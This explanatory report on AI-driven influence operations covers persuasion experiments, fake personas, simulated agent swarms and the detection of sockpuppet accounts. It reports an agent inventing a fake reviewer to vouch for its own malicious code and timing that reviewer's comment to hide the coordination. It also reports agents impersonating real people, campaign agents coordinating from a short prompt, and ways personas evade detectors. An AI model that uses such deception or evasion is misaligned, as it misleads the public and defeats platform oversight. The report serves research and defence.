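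The two sides also disagree about the ethics approval. The researchers said the university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach. The university says the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had seen to personalised ones without consulting it again. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's claim that the lead researcher had left before the study began.

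At first the researchers refused to withhold the results, and the university agreed that suppressing them would be disproportionate, although it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer then announced that the company would make formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and later apologised. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the accuracy of their findings will therefore probably never be fully assessed. Only an abstract remains, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running.

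### Controlled studies of AI argument

Unlike the Zurich experiment, laboratory studies have participants' consent and comparison groups. Most measure how well AI argues without an invented identity.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4 in a structured exchange of about ten minutes. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale just before and just after the debate, and only then learned whether their opponent was human.

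GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who had none (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). An increase of that size would turn an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement into a 64% chance. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result for personalised GPT-4 was also uncertain on the ten topics where opinions were strongest.

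These figures don't mean that most people switched sides. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue. Part of the AI's effect may have been to stop people from persuading themselves of their assigned position.

The study became well known as evidence that AI can exploit personal data, but that evidence is now weaker. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 49%, but the interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the study cannot establish that they helped.

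Much larger experiments suggest that personalisation helps only a little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured agreement from 0 to 100 and compared participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This small gain and the near-identical results for personalised and generic comments in the Zurich study are reasons to doubt that systems such as GoLaxy's would become much more persuasive by profiling their targets.

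Conversation mattered more. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while talking to the same model moved them about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to 3 or 4 points. That is small but not trivial for one chat of about nine minutes.

The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and exchanging personal stories, did worse than the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their conditions.

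When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, even though 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy does not seem to explain why the models were persuasive, because telling one model to fabricate information led it to make more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

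These results support the sceptics in one respect. If a dense supply of facts accounts for most of the persuasion, an operator could get much of the benefit from an openly labelled chatbot. But Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the participant, not who the model claimed to be or how many others seemed to agree with it.

Other studies also suggest that AI can argue persuasively. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites preregistered experiments in which conversations with an AI advocate shifted voters' preferences between candidates by more than conventional video advertisements usually do. Salvi and colleagues' debates compared AI with ordinary participants, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage over experts. These results make it likely that a fake persona run by a current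 model would argue well, though how much the fake identity adds is a separate question.

### Who seems to be speaking

The simplest identity an AI can claim is to be human. Several studies bear on whether this claim makes the AI more persuasive, and most find little or no benefit.

In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought they had faced an AI moved towards their opponent's position more than those who thought they had faced a person (37% higher odds). The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so the direction of causation is unclear. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have inferred from a good argument that a machine had made it.

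*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers. Participants with a human adviser were about evenly split over whether they were talking to a person, and the two groups were persuaded at similar rates (51% and 47%). Among participants with an AI adviser, 94% recognised it as an AI. Those who took it for a human were persuaded more often, but there were few of them.

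Experiments that tell people what they are dealing with avoid the problem of self-selected beliefs. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labeling a chatbot as AI made almost no difference to persuasion, but disclosing that it was meant to persuade reduced the effect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) varied the national origin shown to participants on a model's label. When the label named a rival country, participants had less of the kind of trust in the model that they would place in a person, but they changed their opinions about as much.

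*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found something similar in networks where participants could choose whom to follow. Some of the networks contained a bot that argued for accurate beliefs. Afterwards, 51% of people in those networks reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in networks without one. The bot was still influential, and participants also tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's.

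So pretending to be human may add little by itself. Claimed identity may still matter, because fake personas usually claim more about themselves than being human. Many also offer testimony, such as a nurse's account of her patients, which depends on the speaker being real. The studies of labels mostly tested arguments, for which the speaker's identity matters least.

The experiments could also have missed small effects. Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and that an invented profession adds one point to a message's effect. An experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1²) to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number, but a study the size of Salvi and colleagues' would probably still miss the effect.

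### How many seem to agree

The July agent was trying to create a false consensus when it had Lena Brandt vouch for its code. Direct evidence on this effect is more limited than on the other two, and much of it comes from experiments with groups of robots or AI agents that participants knew were artificial.

Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, in which people go along with a group to fit in, from informational conformity, in which they treat the group's agreement as evidence. The reader in the worked example, who doubled her odds with each endorsement, showed informational conformity.

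Studies of whether people conform to robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews several versions of Solomon Asch's classic experiment, which tests whether a participant will repeat a group's plainly wrong answer. One version with robots found no significant conformity, another found it, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. The review also describes a study in which people changed their liking for a topic more after watching a robot persuade another agent than after the robot addressed them directly. An operator could stage this with two accounts, one of which pretends to be persuaded.

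Groups of language models can have similar effects. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites studies in which several AI personas that shared a participant's identity encouraged donations or changed how biased people were in weighing evidence on social issues. It also notes that normative conformity to machines is generally weaker, but can grow when robots look or behave more like humans. It is reasonable to infer that a group that passes as human would exert more pressure than the robots did, but none of these studies tested this.

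In an experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people interacted with a series of partners and later reviewed nine of the exchanges. They judged whether each partner had been human or AI and rated how willing they were to adopt that partner's wording. Participants resisted wording they attributed to an AI but were drawn to wording close to the group's norm. Someone controlling many accounts could exploit both tendencies by hiding that the accounts are AI and using them to create the norm. However, participants gave these ratings after the interactions, and they were choosing expressions, which is easier than giving up a political belief or accepting a stranger's code.

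To isolate the effect of false consensus, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of apparent supporters. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses much of this design. Participants discuss a topic with three AI agents over four rounds and record their opinion and confidence after each. In one condition, all three agents oppose the participant. In another, one opposes the participant and two agree. In the third, a lone dissenter gradually wins over the other agents.

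This would be a test of sockpuppets only if participants believed that the agents were separate people and the extra agents added no new reasons. If they did add reasons, three opponents might persuade more than one simply because they made more points. A full experiment could give one group a message from a disclosed agent, a second group the same message from an invented engineer, and a third group that message plus two invented colleagues who say only that they agree. If the average shifts were 9, 10 and 12 points (made-up numbers), the argument would account for 9, the claimed identity for 1 and the false consensus for 2. None of the studies above provides real figures for these effects.

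### Paid participants and people who can scroll past

Nearly everyone in the controlled studies took part for money. Salvi and colleagues paid about $3 for a session that typically took 16 minutes, and their participants knew they were in an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two turns with full pay, but people stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversation interesting, though they had already set the time aside for a survey.

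A fake account on a social network has to win that attention first. Suppose 1,000 people see its message and ten of them stop for a conversation that moves them 9 points. The average shift across all 1,000 is 0.09 points, and it falls below 0.04 after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck for the same reason. This bottleneck is also consistent with the low engagement that AI companies report for most operations.

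The Zurich experiment comes closer to ordinary life, because its users were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment. But they had asked strangers to try to change their minds, and they expected replies. Someone who posts an angry comment under a news story hasn't asked to be persuaded and may not read the replies.

Paid studies can also understate a persona's effect. The researcher delivers the message to participants, so the experiment misses cases where people see a message only because its source used a false identity. The moderators of r/changemyview would have turned away an openly declared AI, however good its arguments, and the editors who accepted articles from Iran's invented journalists might have done the same. Readers in such cases may respond only to the argument, but they would not have seen it without the deception.

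Software maintainers and officials also give messages from strangers much more attention, because reading them is part of their role. They resemble paid participants in this respect, so laboratory effects may carry over to them better than to the general public. But they can often check what they are told, as Demir did. None of these experiments tested an invented supporter on someone with a real decision to make.

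## Simulated networks of AI personas

Researchers can't responsibly release thousands of fake personas on a real social network, so some build simulated networks instead. Language models play the fake accounts, and other language models play the people who read their posts. These studies can show how a large group of AI agents behaves when running a campaign, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would respond.

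### The "malicious AI swarm" paper

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

Older bots mostly inflated numbers by repeating scripted messages. The paper, published in *Science*, describes five advances that could make swarms different from these bots. One controller could run thousands of personas that adjust to local conditions and synchronise only occasionally. The agents could map a social network and tailor their approach to each community. Their slang, pictures and posting times would vary, so detectors that look for copied behaviour could miss them. They could test many versions of a message and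 keep the ones that worked. They could also stay in a community for a long time, slowly changing what its members talk about.

Networks of AI personas can do harm mainly by creating a false consensus that seems to span separate communities. Schroeder and colleagues add that a crowd's average judgement is often better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. They also describe swarms that fill the web with text that later AI models learn from, spread doubt about courts and election officials, and harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. People who suspect that many accounts are fake might leave public forums, or trust only celebrities and accounts with many followers.

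Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm "conditional claims that may materialize", and separate them from documented trends. The documented cases include deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. Neither case shows a swarm in operation. Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI can remove the limits of human labour that held such operations back. That would help an operator only if the main limit was labour rather than the audience's lack of interest.

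The wording became more cautious before publication. In Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, a single adversary "can operate" thousands of personas, while in *Science* one "could". The proposed UN-backed "AI Influence Observatory" became a looser network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would publish verified reports of incidents. Under the preprint's proposals, companies would also disclose within 24 hours whether an account was human or automated. In the published version, they would disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated fake activity.

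Other proposals include constant monitoring by platforms with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts for users. AI developers would test their models' persuasiveness with standard tests, and advertisers and app stores could drop platforms that did not comply. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures would be enough, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from. They admit that attackers will adapt to detectors, that identity checks can endanger dissidents, and that a government could use its own "defensive" agents to suppress dissent.

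In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This does not necessarily contradict the reports a month earlier of agents that ran whole campaigns for Iran and others, because the paper reserves the word "swarm" for agents that also adapt and divide up the work among themselves. That definition excludes a network of personas that someone manages centrally. The public accounts of the 2026 campaigns do not establish whether they used swarms or centrally managed networks.

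### Ten agents with one goal

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2026), Orlando, Ye and colleagues from the University of Southern California (USC) and other universities tested whether agents would coordinate without a script. They simulated a small network modelled on X, with 50 agents running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 50 rounds per run.

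The campaign agents always had the same goal, to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. In the first condition they knew only this goal. In the second they also had a list of their teammates. In the third they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers then measured how closely the campaign agents worked together:

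| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Possible links within the group that existed | 75% | 90% | 87% | 45–47% |
| Links that were mutual | 56% | 70% | 65% | 39–41% |
| Similarity of posts (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

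Even when agents did not know who their teammates were, 83% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts. Choosing accounts at random would have given about 18%, since nine of the other 49 agents were teammates. This is probably because an agent looking for posts in favour of the candidate will mostly find posts from its own side. When agents knew who their teammates were, the figure rose to 96%. Joint planning did not raise it further, though it made the agents' posts and re-shares more alike.

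Orlando and colleagues conclude that "simply revealing" who shares the goal can produce nearly as much coordination as joint planning. Their published prompts only partly support this, because agents in the second condition received the list of names together with an order to coordinate, which included the words "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the names from that of the order. It does show that a few sentences were enough to produce this coordination, without anyone planning who would post or re-share what.

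Ordinary agents also re-shared campaign posts more often, rising from 0.75 times per post in the first condition to 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. They did not comment more, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. The re-share figures may be out of date, because they are identical to those in Orlando, Ye and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, which averaged three runs instead of ten.

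A larger test with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, showed a similar pattern. Each agent acted much less often, so only 2.8% of possible links within the campaign existed in the first condition. The share rose to 4.4% when agents could identify their teammates and 4.8% with joint planning. Some smaller models did worse and often had difficulty writing campaign posts that fitted the context.

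*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that this is "already technically possible". That is a fair claim about coordination, but the simulated network had no moderators and never suspended an account, and a fifth of its users belonged to the campaign.

### IO Factory

In August 2026, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presented a much larger simulation that also tracks opinions. Schroeder and two other co-authors had worked on the swarm paper.

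Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians. In the active condition, 1,000 campaign agents joined them, guided by a manager agent that never posted. The baseline condition had the same civilians and platform but no campaign agents or manager. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, while another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of runs for each campaign, using the open model Gemma 4 31B.

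Each civilian's opinion is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian comes across a post, a language model acting as a judge rates whether the post is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. A fixed formula then changes the opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

For example, if persuasiveness is 0.5, trust is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1, confidence is 0.8 and the other terms are 1 (all made-up values), the civilian's opinion rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024 points. Seeing the same post again can have less effect. The researchers calculate the campaign's effect, which they call "lift", by subtracting the average change in the baseline from the average change in the active condition. If trust fell by 0.5 points with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, the lift would be a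 further fall of 0.3 points.

All three opinions moved the way the campaigns intended. The shifts were 0.132 points toward eating insects, 0.130 toward trust in Russia and 0.336 toward lower trust in public institutions. They were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the simulator produces them reliably, but this isn't evidence that people would react the same way. The size of the shifts also depends heavily on an assumption, because the researchers chose the update rate and doubling it would roughly double the shifts.

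The two campaigns differed in topic and in how many opinions they targeted, as well as in direction, so comparing them can't establish whether trust is easier to destroy than to build. Olejnik and colleagues interpret the two campaigns separately.

The simulation can show where the amount people post about a topic doesn't match the shift in their opinions. The lift was almost the same for Russia and for insects, but 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about trust in Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents showed that the system works at that size, but it was not part of the comparison with the baseline.

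### Can language models stand in for the audience?

The audiences in these studies are themselves language models, so a shift in their opinions is not evidence that people would change their minds. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes both sides of the wider debate about such simulations. Supporters value them because they cost little to run and can be very large, and point out that groups of models develop social conventions on their own. Sceptics cite studies in which models failed to reproduce how people behave in economic games.

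Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six language models predict each participant's final view from that person's background, personality and initial view. Only Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the USC simulation, showed an overall bias in one direction. It also had the largest average error, 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

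All six models changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by less each time. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious problem for IO Factory, whose judge has to rate how persuasive each post is. Gemma 4 was not among the six models and might do better, but that isn't a safe assumption. When the models also had to guess the participants' initial views, their predictions were unreliable. Pohl and colleagues warn that even a simulation that starts from real opinions can drift away from them over many rounds.

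Small design choices can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Presenting the same personality description as a list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but made a difference of only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and coauthor Emilio Ferrara also worked on the USC simulation, which used a single model for its main results.

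People who build these simulations largely accept the objection and limit their claims. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, and they see their system as a way to make assumptions explicit and trace their consequences. Orlando and colleagues say their results compare conditions within the simulation and do not estimate real impact. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation study, presents its findings as hypotheses to test on people.

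Ye and colleagues go further in defending the method, arguing that a result deserves more weight if it holds when the design and the model change, even if it remains weaker than evidence from people. This is reasonable, but such checks can't remove a bias that all models share. If every model produces personas that are too easily persuaded, a result could hold across all of them and still be wrong about people.

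The same caution applies to results that favour the sceptics. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, compared one hostile account with four, showing each simulated user the same number of hostile posts in both cases. They found no reliable difference in how far opinion moved. On a scale from −3 to +3, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points more than the single account in one set of models (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 points less in a set of larger models (−0.113 to 0.035).

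This suggests that coordinated accounts may get much of their advantage from reaching more people. But each user saw only one hostile post per round, so none saw several accounts agree at once, as Demir did when Lena Brandt backed up miraholt31. The users were also language models, so the result can't rule out an effect on people.

### Coordination and its traces

The objection is much weaker for the campaign agents than for their audience. A real campaign of this kind would also run on language models, so only the campaign agents' surroundings are artificial. The USC study is therefore good evidence that agents need little instruction to coordinate. An operator who supplies a goal and a list of accounts may not have to plan what each account does.

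This coordination may also leave traces. In the study, the campaign agents mostly re-shared one another, returned each other's attention and wrote similar posts. Ballon reports that the researchers want platforms to look for such patterns across accounts and rely less on the content of single posts.

It is less clear how well these traces distinguish fake personas from sincere supporters. The ordinary agents in the USC study had no shared cause to promote, whereas members of a real fan club or trade union also re-share one another's posts and use the same slogans. IO Factory's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every active run, but Olejnik and colleagues report no baseline score for comparison. The USC researchers also did not tell their agents to hide their coordination, but the agent in AISI's July test tried to hide it by delaying its fake reviewer's comment.

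### Why campaigns may still need local people

These simulations leave out much of the work of reaching an audience, because their campaign agents start with working accounts on a platform that the whole audience uses. In many places, a real campaign would not have that advantage. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, who study Mali and Ethiopia, cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. In a recent survey of 38 African countries, radio was the most widely used source of news.

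They expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms because, they say, small language models that run on ordinary computers have not been tested in coordinated real-world campaigns. Local-language specialists, influencers and people who run accounts would supply knowledge, credibility and access, while AI would supply volume, translation and consistent personas. This is also a forecast, but it fits the operations with the best evidence of reach, which relied on radio, state media and local staff.

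Limited internet access only partly protects people, because many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders are online, and what they read can reach everyone else through radio talk shows and conversation. By then, listeners may no longer have any clues that a claim came from a fake account. Some local people may also help a campaign without knowing it, as the researchers whom Russian operators hired for their fake think tank in Latin America apparently did.

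## Detecting fake personas

Four parties might notice a fake persona: the person it writes to, the platform that hosts its account, the company that supplies the language model, and whoever runs the agent. The person it writes to usually has only the conversation as evidence, while whoever runs the agent may have a record of every step the agent took.

### Whether people can tell

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to pick out the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 284 students and paid online participants. Judges chatted with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen always instructed the language models to pass as human, and in some games also told them to play an introverted young person who knew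 internet culture and used slang.

| AI system | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more than half the time, which is more often than they would have by guessing at random. This was probably because it matched their idea of a human better than many real people did. The human participants had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as the model if they had been given one.

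Giving judges more time did not help them much. In a 15-minute version of the test with 205 other participants, judges mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56% when the models were given a persona. These models are now old, and nobody in the study talked to one for hours or weeks, as the target of a long-running operation might.

Most judges made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may simply have been better at the task. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably more accurate.

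People would probably do worse outside an experiment. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine, and they had a real human to compare it with. Someone who receives a helpful message from a stranger has neither advantage, and may feel rude typing nonsense in reply. Even Demir, who correctly suspected malware in July, thought he was arguing with a human.

On the other hand, Jones and Bergen had picked the best of several personas in an earlier trial, and a less polished one would be easier to spot. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This limitation might offer some protection against personas that agents invent unasked. But the July agent, which ran on a newer model, made up a detailed false reviewer without help.

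The result also depends on the format. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people whole discussions among several users, which is closer to false consensus. Participants found it harder to pick out the human discussion when Llama 3 70B had written the artificial one, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. People may do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45%. Asking a suspicious stranger for a phone call may therefore still help, although the human judges were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

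### Imitating someone the target knows

The operators linked to the MEK had an agent impersonate a real activist to his own contacts. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) reports a small experiment that tested something similar. The researchers built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the real person at the same time.

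The judges identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). With so few rounds, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether knowing someone protects people from an imitation. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a human friend who was also imitating the author, and the judges chose the system seven times, which is also compatible with chance.

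The rules made the judges' task harder than it would be in real life. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the researchers disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. Outside the experiment, a friend could ask about a shared memory that never appeared in a message. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which AI imitations of a volunteer failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

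### Account signals and text classifiers

A platform can examine things its users can't see, such as when someone registered an account, which device and internet address they used, and how often the account posts. Researchers trained older bot detectors on signals like these and on the account's wording. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) explains that these detectors now work less well because they assume that a bot's features and behaviour stay fairly constant and that its language differs from a human's in predictable ways. An account run by a language model can change its features, behaviour and language.

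*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 human accounts, only 86 of which were active. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Detectors trained on older collections of bots did roughly as well as a coin toss, classifying between 39% and 56% of accounts correctly.

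The participants did somewhat better as a group. When the researchers gave more weight to reports from people who were good at spotting bots, 67% of the accounts the group flagged were bots, but the group found only 51% of the bots. The participants didn't improve over the five days, though nobody told them whether their reports were right. Retraining the detectors on examples from the same experiment helped a lot, and combining the detectors with human reports worked best. A platform can retrain its detectors this way only after it has identified part of a campaign.

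Detectors that study who follows whom face a similar problem. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that they scored 60–70% on simulated AI accounts, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. The score combines the share of bots a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Text classifiers look for signs that an AI wrote a message. One common method calculates how likely a language model would be to produce each word, since AI text tends to use likelier words than human text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study. In each pair, the classifier had to choose which conversation was with a human. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. The original human judges were right on 55% of the same pairs.

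Personas misled the language models as well as the human judges. Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI had no persona but 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%, and the human judges' fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because slang and a shy manner don't remove the statistical patterns it detects.

These figures overstate how well GPTZero would work on a platform, because they come from pairs of conversations in which exactly one was guaranteed to be human. When GPTZero classified conversations one at a time, as a platform would need it to, its accuracy was 77%. The AI text also came from models older than the best classifiers, and the human judges often asked questions designed to expose a machine. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with unsuspecting people may contain fewer clues.

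Even a perfect classifier of AI-written text could not identify which personas are fake. Many honest people use AI to translate or tidy up their writing, and a platform that banned them for it would do considerable harm. A person can also write a fake persona's messages without AI.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because fake accounts are much rarer than real ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real accounts. It would flag 9,500 fake accounts and 49,500 real ones.

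- Of the 10,000 fake accounts, it flags 9,500.
- Of the 990,000 real accounts, it flags 49,500.

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags (16%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1% of real accounts. The detectors in the studies above are far less accurate than the one in this example.

User reports are also less reliable when fake accounts are rare. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, 26% of accounts were bots, and six of the seven accounts that people reported four times were bots (86%). Four reports therefore multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by about 17. If four reports were equally informative on a platform where 1% of accounts are fake, they would raise the odds from 1:99 to 17:99, a probability of about 15%.

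Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator, though its figures are for posts and other content, not fake accounts. About one in ten of the company's removals was a mistake, but these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content overall. Both figures are correct, so a company can report whichever sounds better.

### What groups of accounts reveal

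Coordination analysis examines many accounts together. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the aim as finding abnormal consistency within a group. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists the usual traces, including identical text, posting times, and hashtags, links or accounts that the group promotes together. Investigators can also look for shared infrastructure, such as one server behind many websites.

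An unreliable detector can give strong evidence about a group of accounts. Suppose that investigators find 20 accounts that use the same server, and run the detector from the example on all of them. It should flag about one if the accounts belong to real people, and about 19 if they are fake. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it would wrongly flag ten or more of 20 real accounts is about one in 90 million.

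A detector's mistakes about different accounts are often related. Members of a new campaign group may all have recent accounts, post the same slogans and become active on the same day, so a detector could flag most of them for the same innocent reasons. Scala recommends looking for several kinds of evidence that point the same way, such as timing, infrastructure and choice of targets, though even this is not proof. Scala also advises analysts to judge separately how confident they are and how much harm the suspected operation could do. Weak evidence of a serious threat might justify closer monitoring but not a ban.

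Varied AI text removes some of these traces. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels and inserted AI-written campaigns among them, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Methods that search for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed when a campaign reworded its messages, left out the links or spread out its posts. A method that compares messages by meaning still found loud campaigns, including translated ones, but missed quiet ones.

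Its false alarms also fell more heavily on some political perspectives than others. A platform that acted on them automatically could unintentionally silence one side of a conflict more than the other. Another reason timing was a weak clue is that about one in ten forwarded messages in the real data went out within roughly two minutes of the original, so ordinary channels can look synchronised.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also inserted the campaigns into a simulated copy of Telegram, where every detector failed. Messages in the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those in the real channels, so the campaigns did not stand out. This is a reason to be careful with detection results from any simulated network.

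### Evidence from real operations

The campaigns in that study were artificial, though the background messages were real. For real operations, the best evidence comes from companies that removed them. Every influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form. One Russian network gave its invented people AI-generated photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. But Meta says it found the networks through their behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which AI does not easily hide.

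For example, a Russian network that targeted Hungary set up some of its Facebook pages months in advance and posted legitimate news on them, then renamed the pages simultaneously just before its campaign began. Better-written posts would not have hidden the simultaneous renaming. Timing also exposed the French agency with about 70 false news sites. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and shared hosting then tied them to a single operator.

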